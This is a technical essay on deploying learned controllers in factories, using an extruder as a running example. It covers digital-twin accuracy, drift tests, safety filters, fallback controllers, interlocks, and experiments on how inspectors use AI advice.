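The clearest bench result comes from a pendulum balanced on a motor-driven cart. Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one controller on a detailed model and another on a simplified one that left out damping and some of the inertia. Both worked in simulation, and the second balanced the pendulum even on the detailed model, though the cart strayed slightly past its permitted range. In the laboratory, the controller from the simplified model failed in three of five runs, two of them within about five seconds, and shook constantly in the other two. The controller from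 the detailed model kept the pendulum up even when someone tapped it about 14 degrees off balance.

Xu and Tran's analysis suggests that the damping on the cart matters, although it had looked unimportant when they examined the system without a controller. A twin can therefore pass inspection by itself and fail once a controller relies on it. The two controllers did differ in a broader simulation test, which ran them on the detailed model from about 81,000 starting positions and speeds. The controller trained on the simplified model stabilised the pendulum in 20% of cases, and the other did so in 57%.

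Other machines show milder losses. On a hydraulic test rig, *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (2026) found that an agent trained only in simulation had force errors 13 to 17% larger than one trained on the rig, for three of four test signals. A conventional controller with fixed gains matched or beat the simulation-trained agent on all four. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026), a controller for a fusion device tracked its targets well in simulation but had a steady error on the real machine, where the signals were noisier and the actuators had delays that the model lacked. Testing a controller in a second simulator doesn't guarantee that it will work on the real machine either. One controller in *Data-driven control of hydraulic impact hammers under strict operational and control constraints*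 (2026) still worked in a second simulator, but its success rate fell sharply on the real hydraulic arm.

None of these machines is a production line. An extruder is slower and far more tolerant of error than a balanced pendulum, so a lasting offset seems more likely than a collapse. For chemical plants, *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) argues that realistic process behaviour is hard to capture in a simulator, and favours training controllers on the plant's own records.

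*Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2025) points out that when a process varies randomly, a more accurate simulator does not necessarily produce a better controller, although the pendulum example supports making the twin more accurate. In *Reinforcement Twinning with Twin-Guided Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification* (2026), a version that left its twin fixed ended up with better control than one that kept updating it. It matters where the twin is accurate. Aljalbout and colleagues cite work in which accuracy near the settings a good controller would use was more valuable than uniform accuracy, and an engineer can learn little about the twin's accuracy at those settings from its average error over last month's production.

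### Drift, and two tests for it

An accurate twin can become inaccurate over months or within hours. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey that covers the control of particle accelerators, counts changes in the real machine as a separate source of the gap between it and a simulator that stays the same. On polymer lines, according to Gu and colleagues, a new lot of material can shift the process suddenly, while dies and heaters wear gradually and then change abruptly at maintenance.

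Liveline's software checks for drift weekly, using two common tests that compare recent sensor readings with the training data. The population stability index (PSI) sorts readings into bins. If p is a bin's share of the training data and q its share of recent data, then

PSI = sum over all bins of (p − q) × ln(p / q)

For melt pressure on the extruder, in three bins, this might give:

| Pressure | Training data (p) | This week (q) | (p − q) × ln(p / q) |
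|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| Middle | 60% | 50% | 0.018 |
| High | 20% | 40% | 0.139 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.226 |

By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 means moderate change, and anything higher means significant change that calls for action. Ba (2026) argues in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* that these bands have no statistical basis, because the PSI that chance alone produces depends on the number of bins and readings. The proper test multiplies the PSI by nm/(n + m), where n and m are the sizes of the two samples, and compares the result with a chi-squared threshold, which is 5.99 for three bins at the 5% level. With 100 readings in each sample, the example gives 11.3, which indicates a real change. With 20 in each, it gives 2.3, which could easily be due to chance. But Ba's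 theory assumes independent readings. Barrel temperatures taken one second apart nearly repeat each other, so even the corrected test would raise too many alarms on such data.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs no bins. It compares the share of readings at or below each possible value in the two samples and takes the largest difference. In the example, 80% of the training readings but only 60% of this week's are in the low or middle range, so the difference is at least 0.20. With 100 readings in each sample, the 5% threshold is about 0.19, so a difference of 0.20 is just enough to indicate a change.

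Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with no drift. With 50 records a day, PSI raised a false alarm on all 30 days. With 100 it did so on 29, with 150 on about 12 and with 200 on fewer than two. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave false alarms on less than one day on average at every sample size. Ba's formula explains much of the trouble with small samples. With ten bins and 50 readings, chance alone gives an average PSI of about 0.18, close to Singh's alarm threshold of 0.2. Automatic sensors easily supply more than 200 readings a day, so on a factory floor this is mainly a problem for measurements that people take by hand.

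The two tests have a more serious limitation. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* that each test examines one variable at a time, so neither can detect a change in how variables move together. For example, if a hot barrel used to go with a slow screw and now goes with a fast one, the temperatures and speeds can each have exactly the same spread as before.

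The relation between inputs and output can also change while the inputs stay the same. Suppose a new lot of plastic flows more easily. The PID loops hold the barrel at 200 °C whatever is in it, so the temperature readings look normal, but the same screw speed now gives a different width. If the learned controller then corrects the width, the clearest remaining sign of the change is in those corrections, which Bainbridge wanted designers to monitor.

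Drift tests that check several variables at once need care. The best one that Pullu and colleagues tried on a table of 137.5 million rows from an online retailer caught 80% of strong artificial drift with 3% false alarms, but could not reliably detect weak drift. Singh ran a test from the same family with default settings, and it detected almost nothing. Pullu and colleagues' version of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm every time because some columns behaved like identification numbers. Batch numbers and timestamps in a factory's data could have the same effect.

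A weekly check is also slow. At 60 pieces a minute, day and night, the line makes about 600,000 pieces between checks. The width gauge should catch most bad lots much sooner, so the weekly tests are better seen as a way to decide when to retrain. Liveline lists faster detection of sudden changes as future work.

### When each station looks after itself

A controller beside one machine is usually scored on that machine's performance. Suppose the extruder's controller is scored only on readings from the width gauge. A hotter barrel makes the width steadier, so the controller raises the temperature by six degrees. The strip then reaches the cutter warmer than before and shrinks after cutting, so pieces that should measure 25 cm measure 24.7 cm, just under the lower limit. The extruder's screen shows its best week yet, but the rejects turn up at the packing table, and the plant's records attribute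 them to the cutter.

A second learned controller at the cutter might respond by cutting longer pieces, which works until the first controller changes the temperature again. Each controller is now part of the process the other controls, but neither one's digital twin includes the other controller. CISA lists this kind of tighter coupling among the ways AI can raise the risk of cascading failure.

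Giving one controller the whole line would remove the conflict but make the learning problem much harder. Müller, Wenzel and Windisch (2025), in *LineFlow*, built a simulator of production lines and trained reinforcement learning programs to manage tasks such as routing parts and reassigning workers. The programs came close to the best possible result on small problems with known solutions, but struggled on complex lines of industrial scale. These experiments tested control of the whole line and did not measure how often local controllers harm the next station in real factories.

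### Old pictures and shared sensors

A controller beside the machine keeps running when the network fails, but supervisors may then see out-of-date readings. Suppose the link to the control room drops at 14:00, when the screen shows 40.0 mm and 60 revolutions a minute. By 14:10 the controller has raised the speed to 66 to compensate for a partly blocked die. The supervisor still sees 60, and could mistake the unchanging 40.0 mm for excellent control. If the supervisor now enters 61 and the network holds the command until the link returns, the machine will slow by 5 revolutions a minute instead of speeding up by 1.

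Any delay in the data on the screen adds to the time an operator takes to notice a problem. Liveline's control loop must not act on old data, but a person has no such protection unless the screen shows when each reading arrived. Real readings flicker in the last digit, so an experienced operator may become suspicious of a perfectly flat line. When the link returns, the local computer fills in the missing data. The stored record then has no gap, and an investigator could wrongly conclude that the supervisor watched the speed climb for ten minutes and did nothing.

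A display can also be up to date but wrong. Suppose dirt on the width gauge adds 0.4 mm to every reading. The strip is 40.0 mm wide, but the gauge reads 40.4, so the controller slows the screw until the gauge reads 40.0. The strip is now 39.6 mm wide. Software keeps adjusting the twin to match the gauge, so the twin soon predicts 40.0 as well, and the screen shows the measurement and prediction in agreement.

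If two independent instruments each fail on one day in 100, both would fail on the same day only once in 10,000 days. But a gauge and a twin fitted to that gauge can give the same wrong value on one day in 100. Without updating, the twin would have predicted 39.6 mm from the screw speed and temperatures while the gauge read 40.0, and the difference would have exposed the fault. Updating a twin protects it from drift but also removes its value as a check on the gauge. With only one gauge, software cannot reliably distinguish dirt on the sensor from a new lot of plastic.

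CISA advises plants to train operators to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. On the extruder, measuring the strip with a hand-held caliper or weighing a metre of it would be enough.

### Which model was running?

Lee, Su and colleagues (2026) note in *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* that models trained on one machine, line or factory often do poorly on another. Plants therefore end up with many models. Gu and colleagues manage more than 200 pairs on ten lines, each pair made up of a twin and the controller trained on it, and Liveline retrains these 400-plus models about three times a quarter. A replacement controller may be a different type of neural network or come from a different learning algorithm, so what an operator learned about how the old controller behaved may not apply.

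Suppose the edge computer on line 4 is switched off during an update and comes back running version 12 while the other lines run version 13. Operators on line 4 complain that the controller overreacts, but an engineer tests version 13 and finds nothing wrong. If the versions of a controller and its twin no longer match in this way, predictions on the screen may also come from a model that the controller never trained on.

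Logs often lack the detail needed to settle such questions. If the edge computer and the operator's screen write setpoints through the same account, the log records that the speed changed from 60 to 66 but not whether a person or a program changed it. CISA recommends keeping an inventory of every AI component and everything that depends on it, logging inputs and outputs with timestamps, and giving the AI an identity distinct from those of users and ordinary machines. A useful log would also need the model's version number. Storing an entry for every action costs little, but an edge computer that forwards only alerts and summaries leaves out the entries an investigator would want.

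### What a watching person could catch

In the extruder example, an operator who is already looking at the screen needs two and a half minutes to get from the first wrong reading to a settled correction, and the line makes 150 pieces in that time. Gradual wear and lasting offsets allow far more time, and a person can catch them by watching the controller's corrections and the finished pieces as well as the width. Problems passed downstream also develop slowly enough to catch, but the packer is the one who can see them. A person can catch a sudden change of material too, though the line will produce some scrap first.

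A badly trained controller that begins to swing is easy to see. Someone may have time to switch it off on an extruder, but they will not on a fast machine, since two of the pendulum runs were over in about five seconds. Watching the screen more closely hardly helps with a frozen display or a dirty gauge, because both make the screen look better than usual. Someone at the machine with a caliper could find either fault in a minute. A wrong model version may cause no symptoms until conditions change, and to find it someone has to compare the version number on the device with the one on the plant's list.

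## Limits, fallbacks and interlocks around a learned controller

After major surgery, a patient may be able to press a button on a pump to take morphine. Nobody can verify that the patient will press it sensibly, so the pump has to prevent an overdose whatever the patient does. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, uses this case to explain how a safe system can contain a part that nobody can prove correct. A learned controller is another such part. A plant may want one because it holds the strip's width better than people do, but have no way to show that it will never call for something dangerous. Engineers can let the controller propose settings and leave safety to simpler equipment around it that they can check.

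The extruder can serve as a test case. Its controller learned from a faulty digital twin and now selects 212 °C for one barrel zone and a screw speed of 70 revolutions a minute, both outside the range the operators have used. At 10:00, the controller sends these settings to the PLC while the line is running at 200 °C and 60 revolutions a minute.

### Limits on each setting

Suppose the PLC's program allows 190 to 210 °C and 55 to 65 rpm, and lets the temperature change by at most 1 °C and the speed by at most 1 rpm each minute. The PLC replaces any proposal outside these limits with the closest allowed value, which engineers call clamping. At 10:01 the settings are therefore 201 °C and 61 rpm. The speed stops rising at 10:05, when it reaches 65 rpm, and the temperature at 10:10, when it reaches 210 °C.

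An engineer can test this rule in an afternoon by entering absurd values. The rule holds for any controller, so nobody has to retest it when a new version arrives. The rate limit also gives people time to react. With these limits, the controller that drifted 30 revolutions a minute off in five minutes would be only 5 off. However, the limit also slows good corrections, so a change from 60 to 59 now takes a minute.

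Separate limits on each setting do not account for how the settings combine. A faster screw heats the plastic more through friction. Suppose the melt on this machine settles at the barrel temperature plus one degree for every revolution a minute above 50, and the plastic discolours above 220 °C. Normal settings of 200 °C and 60 revolutions a minute give a melt temperature of 210 °C. The upper limits of 210 °C and 65 revolutions a minute give 225 °C, so the strip comes out yellow even though each setting is within its band.

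### A simpler controller in reserve

A plant can deal with such combinations by monitoring the process itself and handing control to a simpler controller when the process nears trouble. The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) described in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. They justified it partly with an anecdote from industry, in which a research department found new setpoints that improved a product and showed this on a pilot plant, but the factory never adopted them. The technician who wrote the PLC programs had left, the last attempt to change the code had stopped the whole process, and the line manager did not want another attempt.

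Simplex pairs a complex controller, which may contain any number of mistakes, with a simple one that engineers trust. A monitor compares the state of the plant with a description of acceptable states. Sha and colleagues divide all states into operational ones, mishaps (damage or injury) and the hazardous states in between, and the monitor has to act while there is still some margin before a mishap. The complex controller can reach the equipment only through the trusted unit, which can therefore lock it out.

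On the extruder, the fallback could be the old recipe of 200 °C and 60 revolutions, held by the PLC's ordinary loops. No sensor fits in the melt, so the monitor estimates its temperature from the barrel thermocouple and the screw speed. Suppose the melt follows the settings with a delay of two minutes:

| Time | Settings | Melt now | Melt in two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 200 °C, 60 rev/min | 210 °C | 210 °C |
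| 10:03 | 203 °C, 63 rev/min | 212 °C | 216 °C |
| 10:05 | 205 °C, 65 rev/min | 216 °C | 220 °C |
| 10:07 | 207 °C, 65 rev/min | 220 °C | 222 °C |

The monitor has to switch to the fallback at 10:05, when the melt is still four degrees below its limit of 220. If it waits until the melt reaches the limit, the temperature will peak at 222 whatever the fallback does. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour, which has not yet hit anything but can no longer brake in time. The paper distinguishes the constraint set, which contains every state that currently breaks no rule, from the smaller safe set, which contains the states from which the control system can keep obeying the rules. A monitor has to keep the system within the safe set.

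Under Sha's switching rule, the system rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts all others. His real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight software was new and complex. Its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The new software was supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the old laws could handle.

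In 1995, Sha and colleagues demonstrated their system on a balanced pendulum and invited visitors to put bugs into its control software while it ran. The bugs could not make the pendulum balance worse than it did under the trusted controller. The researchers also proved a time limit for a version with three computers, in which two watch the one in charge. Once a violation is detectable, the computer in charge loses control within twice the longest sampling period among the three, or 20 milliseconds if that period is 10 milliseconds. The proofs and the demonstration are good evidence that the switching works, but they don't show whether anyone can correctly describe the safe states of a particular factory machine.

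The monitor can also switch back too soon. If it returns control at 10:10, as soon as the old recipe is back in place, the learned controller proposes 212 and 70 again and the cycle repeats six times an hour. Hobbs and colleagues call such rapid switching chatter and warn that it can wear out actuators. A latched monitor avoids chatter by staying with the fallback until a separate condition is met, such as a person's approval.

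### The nearest safe action

A safety filter changes a proposal only as much as necessary. For the extruder's steady settings, the calculation is

minimise (temperature − 212)² + (speed − 70)²

subject to temperature + (speed − 50) ≤ 220, and to the two bands. The answer is 206 °C and 64 revolutions, at which the melt settles at exactly 220. The formula counts one degree and one revolution as equally large changes, and an engineer has to decide whether that is sensible.

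Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, give a version that also deals with time. At every step, their predictive safety filter looks for a plan of n future actions, u₀ to uₙ₋₁, whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed action p:

minimise ‖u₀ − p‖

The plan must meet these conditions:

| In symbols | On the extruder |
|---|---|
| x₀ = x(now) | The plan starts from the present state of the line |
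| xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ) | A model predicts each following state |
| xᵢ in X, uᵢ in U | Temperatures and settings stay within their limits at every step |
| (xᵢ, uᵢ) in Z | The plan stays where the model is known to be accurate |
| xₙ in S | The plan ends in a state that a known simple controller can hold safely for good |

The filter applies only the first action of each plan, then solves the problem again at the next step. If it finds no new plan, it falls back on the rest of the previous one, which already leads to safety, and then hands the line over to the simple controller.

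The condition on Z matters when a controller has exploited errors in a digital twin. On the extruder, the condition rules out any setting above 205 °C or 65 revolutions, so the filter outputs exactly those two values.

No real model is exact, so the full version tightens the limits for later steps, where prediction errors have had time to grow. It might allow 220 °C now but only 217 °C in five minutes. It guarantees, with a probability chosen in advance, that the process stays within every limit at every step. This is much stronger than guaranteeing each decision with the same probability, because a controller that acts once a second and stays within the limits 99.99% of the time would still break one about three times in an eight-hour shift. Wabersich and Zeilinger illustrated the method on a simulated pendulum.

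### Interlocks and the emergency stop

The monitor, the filter and the PLC's heating loop all rely on the same barrel thermocouple. Suppose it works loose over an hour until it reads 60 °C low. The heating loop keeps the reading at 205 °C, so the software detects nothing unusual while the steel's temperature rises towards 265 °C. The separate temperature switch cuts power to the heaters at 260 °C. This interlock has its own sensor and relay, so it works regardless of which controller is running or what that controller proposed.

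By that time the line has run for 55 minutes with overheated plastic and made 3,300 pieces, most or all of them scrap. The switch is meant to prevent gas and fire, so the plant needs another check to protect the product, and even a quick look at the strip would be enough.

If the temperature switch fails as well, someone who smells burning can press the emergency stop. On this extruder, the button cuts power to the heaters, screw, rollers and cutter, and they stay off until a person releases it. Its main purpose is to protect someone caught in a moving part. It's less suited to overheating, because a stopped screw leaves the hot plastic in the barrel, where it keeps decomposing. Somebody also has to be close enough to notice the problem and reach the button.

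Several layers of protection make accidents rarer because, if the layers fail independently, their failure probabilities multiply. If the controller proposes a dangerous action ten times a year and the filter misses one in 100, the interlock is needed once in ten years. If the interlock also fails one time in 100, an accident happens about once in 1,000 years. But if one in ten of the filter's misses has a cause that also disables the interlock, such as a fault in a shared thermocouple, an accident happens about once in 90 years. In this example, making the layers independent would prevent more accidents than improving the filter.

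By the same calculation, if a plant removes the filter because the interlock "will catch it anyway", the interlock is needed ten times a year instead of once in ten years. That moves it into the stricter class of safety functions, those needed at least once a year, so its original assessment no longer applies.

### Optimisation software outside, or the PLC as software

Plants also have to decide where the learned software should run. The NAMUR Open Architecture keeps it outside core control. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industry, designed the architecture so that existing plants could use more of their data without changing the control system. *MTP and NOA* (NAMUR, ProcessNet, VDMA and ZVEI, 2021) describes a second data channel that carries readings out to monitoring and optimisation programs and cannot affect the core. Those programs can send requests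 back only through a gate called verification of request. NAMUR's *WG 2.8 Automation Architectures* dates the detailed recommendation for the gate, NE 178, to March 2025.

Pakala and Diedrich (2024), in *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*, worked from published details of the draft and built such a gate for a single water tank. Applied to the extruder, its checks would run as follows:

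1. **Authentication and authorisation:** the gate establishes which program is asking and whether it may.
2. **Verification:** the gate tests the request against true-or-false rules that the plant's owner has written. A request for 212 °C fails here if the rule says "no more than 210".
3. **Mapping:** the gate translates an acceptable request, such as "run zone 3 at 205", into a change to a particular variable in the PLC.
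4. **Acceptance:** the gate checks that the plant is ready, for example that a person who has to be present is there.
5. **Mapping verification:** the gate checks that the change is still needed and possible. If a request involves several changes, the plant makes all of them or none.

The gate stores every request and reply with a timestamp. In the tank example, an outside program may ask to close the inlet valve, but the gate rejects the request if the water level is below the midpoint between the upper and lower thresholds. Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request* adds that the replies show the requester how far a request has progressed without revealing how the plant's automation works.

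This gate rejects a bad proposal and returns a response, whereas a clamp would trim the proposal to fit the limits. Rejection works better for an optimiser that suggests a new temperature every hour than for a controller that acts every second. Because the optimiser is separate from core control, it can also crash without stopping the line. NAMUR, ProcessNet, VDMA and ZVEI therefore expect lower availability from such software than from core control.

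A software PLC, by contrast, runs as a program on an ordinary local server, perhaps beside the twin and the learned controller. *Open systems unlock value*, a 2018 trade article, describes a related design alongside NAMUR's, in which an on-site data centre for real-time computing is connected to small configurable control nodes that handle inputs and outputs. A plant with such a server can update its programs in one place and pass data between them quickly. But the PLC program may then share a processor, an operating system and a power supply with the software it is supposed to restrain. A learned controller that takes too much processor time could make the PLC miss its 10-millisecond deadline.

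Sha lists three properties that engineers should verify in any such mixture, and they are a good test for a software PLC. Faults in the complex program must not corrupt the simple one (protection), the simple one must always run on time (timeliness), and it must keep working through every fault the designers have allowed for (fault tolerance). The 1995 design gave each module separate memory and offered higher priority for the safety program as one way to protect its timing. A shared server can therefore be made safe, but someone has to show that it is, and may have to show it again after an update. NAMUR's arrangement is easier to defend for an existing plant because it leaves the core unchanged. Under either design, the 260 °C switch should remain a separate device.

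### What the guarantees depend on

Each layer's guarantee comes with conditions:

| Layer | Guarantee | Holds only if |
|---|---|---|
| Band and rate limit | The PLC never uses a setpoint outside the band or changes one too fast | The band is well chosen and no program can bypass it |
| Monitor and fallback | The process stays within its limits whatever the learned controller proposes | The sensors are right, the switch comes early enough, and the fallback suits the machine as it is today |
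| Safety filter | The same, with smaller corrections | The sensors and the model are right, and the computer finishes each calculation in time |
| Interlock | Power goes off at the trip point | Its own sensor and relay work, and removing power makes the machine safe |
| Emergency stop | Power goes off when someone presses the button | Someone is there and notices |

The most easily forgotten condition is that the sensors must read correctly. Sha and colleagues assumed that the plant's state can be observed, and Wabersich and Zeilinger's calculation starts from a known current state, but factories usually measure only part of the state. *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems* (2022) proposed a predictive filter for partly measured systems, and its authors knew of no earlier one. Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking that every component is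 still sending signals and that readings are in a reasonable range. Neither check would catch the loose thermocouple, which kept reading 205.

The safe region can be wrong too. If a stiffer lot of plastic gains 1.5 degrees from each extra revolution instead of one, the filter's settings of 205 °C and 65 revolutions produce a melt at 227.5 °C, while the filter still calculates 220 °C. Any weakness in the twin, including drift, carries over to the filter. A large disturbance may also push the process past a limit before the filter can act, and the basic calculation then has no solution. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) extends the method so that it steers the process back within the limits.

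Making the safe region smaller can cause a filter to interrupt so often that people switch it off. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this problem with a system that automatically pulls F-16 fighters out of dives. During its development, one pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch it off, so its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". In May 2016 the system saved a student pilot who had passed out, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The untrusted controller in that case was a human, but operators would also switch off a filter on an extruder if it kept interrupting good production.

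### Permitted steps that add up to harm

Even if a filter approves every action, the actions together can still harm the plant, because harm sometimes depends on a total that nobody included in the model. Plastic caught in a corner of the die may withstand 218 °C for ten minutes but char after six hours. A controller that moves the barrel between 195 and 205 °C all day stays within the temperature band and the rate limit, but the strip's width swings and the heaters wear. If the PLC had only a rate limit, a steady change of one degree a minute would add up to 60 degrees in an hour.

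Engineers can write some of these totals into the rules. A limit of 20 degrees of movement per hour, counting both directions, would stop the constant swinging after 20 minutes. They can also add hours of heat exposure to the filter's state x, so that the plan has to respect it. But someone must first think of the quantity that matters. The harm may also occur at a station the model leaves out, such as the cutter. Hobbs and colleagues therefore treat such systems as a supplement to confidence in the main controller, not a substitute for it.

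### A fallback that nobody uses

A good learned controller rarely needs its fallback, so the fallback can become unreliable through disuse. Bainbridge saw much the same problem with human operators, whose skills decline when they seldom use them. The old recipe of 200 °C and 60 revolutions worked well when people used it daily, but the plant may since have changed the die, the plastic and a heater. The Boeing 777's secondary control laws had decades of use behind them, but a factory's old recipe is no longer used daily once the learned controller takes over.

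Hidden faults also collect in equipment that stands idle. Suppose a fault that would disable the fallback arises on average once in ten years, and that nobody can notice it without a test. With a monthly test, the chance that the fallback is broken when needed averages about 0.4%. With a yearly test it is about 5%. If nobody has tested it for five years, the chance is

1 − e^(−5/10) ≈ 39%

Running the fallback program in the background is a partial solution. When Sha and colleagues brought new software into service, they first had it calculate outputs from live data, which the system monitored but did not use until they had settled. A plant could do the same permanently with its old controller. This would show that the program still runs, but not that its settings still make good strip. A better test is to let the fallback run the line for an hour every week. The plant would lose a little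 quality, but the operators would get some of the practice that Bainbridge wanted for them.

### Training a controller to respect limits

*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) explains why training alone does not normally prevent a learned controller from proposing unsafe actions. Standard reinforcement learning only maximises a score, and most methods that do handle limits ensure that the finished controller obeys them on average. Process plants typically need it to obey them at every step, during training as well as afterwards. For example, a melt that spends 95% of its time at 210 °C and 5% at 240 °C averages 211.5 °C, which is below a limit of 220 °C, but one piece in twenty is ruined.

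Recent research therefore tends to combine learning with a filter. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained the filter itself, which removes the need for an accurate model of the process. Because they kept the mathematical form of an optimisation problem, they could formally certify that the trained filter stays safe. In numerical tests it was safer, intervened less and took less computing time than conventional model-based filters and ordinary neural networks. If the result carries over to factories, plants would no longer have to meet one of the hardest conditions in the table above.

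*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) tested filters on a simulated car. One version simulated what would happen after each proposed action and allowed the action only if the car could still reach a known safe state. The filter was provably valid because a stationary car is safe. Many machines on a production line have an equally simple safe state, but an extruder full of hot plastic and many chemical reactors do not. A plant would still have to find its own safe state and show that the fallback can reach it.

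### Decisions that people make beforehand

Each layer implements an earlier human decision. On the extruder, the process engineer chose the 210 °C limit and the safety engineer chose 260 °C for the switch. Supervising a fast controller consists largely of making such choices. CISA advises plants to set thresholds in advance for returning control to systems without AI. It also advises them to have vendors specify when AI features can be disabled, and to give the operator control over disabling them. CISA says large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions, which would rule out letting a chatbot adjust the limits.

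Requests to loosen a limit usually come after the controller has performed well. If it spends weeks at 210 °C and the strip is excellent, somebody will suggest 215. Its good record doesn't support that change, because it all comes from within the present band. At 215 °C and 65 revolutions, the melt would reach 230. The process engineer should repeat the calculation and, if a trial still seems worthwhile, widen the band for one supervised shift, after which the old value returns automatically. The learned controller's account should have no permission to change the limits.

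The plant also needs to specify who can authorize a restart. It might let the line operator return control to the learned controller after the first handover to the fallback in a shift, but require the process engineer to do so after a second. After the 260 °C switch trips, a technician should find the cause before anyone resets it. If the switch reset itself at 250 °C, the PLC would still be reading the loose thermocouple and would turn the heaters back on, so the barrel temperature would cycle between 250 and 260 °C until somebody noticed.

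## Laboratory experiments with people supervising machines

Even with limits and interlocks, people still have to decide, for example, whether a flagged part is defective or which alarm to deal with first. Researchers have measured how well people make these decisions with different kinds of software support, usually in sessions of two hours or less. The results only partly fit the idea of automation bias, or over-reliance on a computer's output. In the most realistic experiment, factory workers made nearly all their mistakes by rejecting correct advice.

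### Circuit boards, with and without a heatmap

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, ran that experiment at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. Forty-eight employees, with an average of nearly 14 years' experience, each judged 200 photographs of circuit boards. Twenty-eight of the boards had a defect, such as a missing component. Everyone saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and an image-recognition program's score from 0 to 100, with scores below 90 suggesting a defect. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap, which coloured the part of the photograph where the program had detected a possible fault. Both groups saw the same scores, and the workers always made the final decision.

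| | Worker with score only | Worker with score and heatmap | Program alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Program's correct verdicts that the worker overruled | 6.5% | 1.4% | |
| Program's wrong verdicts that the worker overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | |
| Time per board | 5.0 seconds | 4.9 seconds | |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good boards that a person passes and the share of defective boards that they reject. Because 86% of the boards are good, someone who passes every board is right 86% of the time but has a balanced accuracy of 50%.

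On these boards, workers who saw only the score made more mistakes than the program did by itself. The program's figures work out to five wrong verdicts in 200, with two defective boards passed and three good ones rejected. A typical worker with only the score corrected four of those five but also overruled about 13 of the 195 correct verdicts. A worker with the heatmap corrected nearly all five and overruled about three correct ones. Most of the heatmap's benefit came from workers overruling fewer correct verdicts.

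No group worked without the program, so the experiment didn't measure how well these employees inspect boards unaided. The figures for wrong verdicts also come from only five photographs, which happened to be ones where people could see the program's mistake. When Senoner and colleagues ran a similar test with 113 radiologists looking for lung lesions, heatmaps again raised balanced accuracy, from 79.1% to 83.8%. But the radiologists with heatmaps overruled 51% of the program's wrong verdicts, while those who saw only the score overruled 58%.

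Senoner and colleagues began with 56 employees. They left out six who ran out of time and two who approved every board, though a factory's results would include the work of such inspectors. They also checked their results with everyone included.

### Chocolate bars, with the box in the wrong place

A heatmap can be wrong even when the verdict is right. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) reports two experiments on this problem. In each, 30 people from a university's pool of volunteers viewed photographs of a mould holding 81 chocolate bars and had five seconds to decide whether one of the bars was faulty. Before each photograph, they saw a message with the verdict of a simulated AI system. In half of the main trials, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the verdict was "faulty". The researchers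 wrote the verdicts and placed the boxes themselves, so they could control every error. In 30% of trials, the system missed a fault, reported one that did not exist, or put the box on a sound bar instead of the faulty one.

The second experiment used only the hardest type of fault, a small fracture. Each participant saw 100 faulty moulds with boxes and 100 without:

| System's output on a faulty mould | Moulds | Missed when people saw the verdict only | Missed when the system could also show a box |
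|---|---|---|---|
| "Faulty", with the box on the fault | 70 | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| "Faulty", with the box on a sound bar | 15 | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| "Okay", with no box | 15 | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| All faulty moulds | 100 | 34% | 17% |

The boxes halved the number of missed faults and cut the average decision from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds. But of the 17 faults that people still missed, about 16 were ones that the system had also got wrong, by misplacing the box or by calling the mould sound. Without boxes, such cases made up only 11 of 34. The boxes made people better inspectors and a poorer check on the system. (The increase in the third row could be due to chance, but the one in the second row was too large for that.)

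Eye tracking showed how the misplaced boxes worsened people's judgements. People spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould instead of 2.6, and looked at the real fault in 54% of trials instead of 75%. They looked inside the box, found sound chocolate and often concluded that the verdict was wrong too. Blind trust doesn't explain these errors, because anyone who accepted the verdict without checking would have been right. People may not have realised that a correct verdict can come with a wrong explanation. Müller and colleagues also suggest that people were saving effort, since checking one bar is much quicker than checking 81.

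The first experiment used six types of fault, some of them easy to see, and its effects were smaller. Misplaced boxes raised the share of missed faults from 17.2% to 27.4%. The bare verdict was little help on this task, as people made about as many errors with it as they did in trials without AI.

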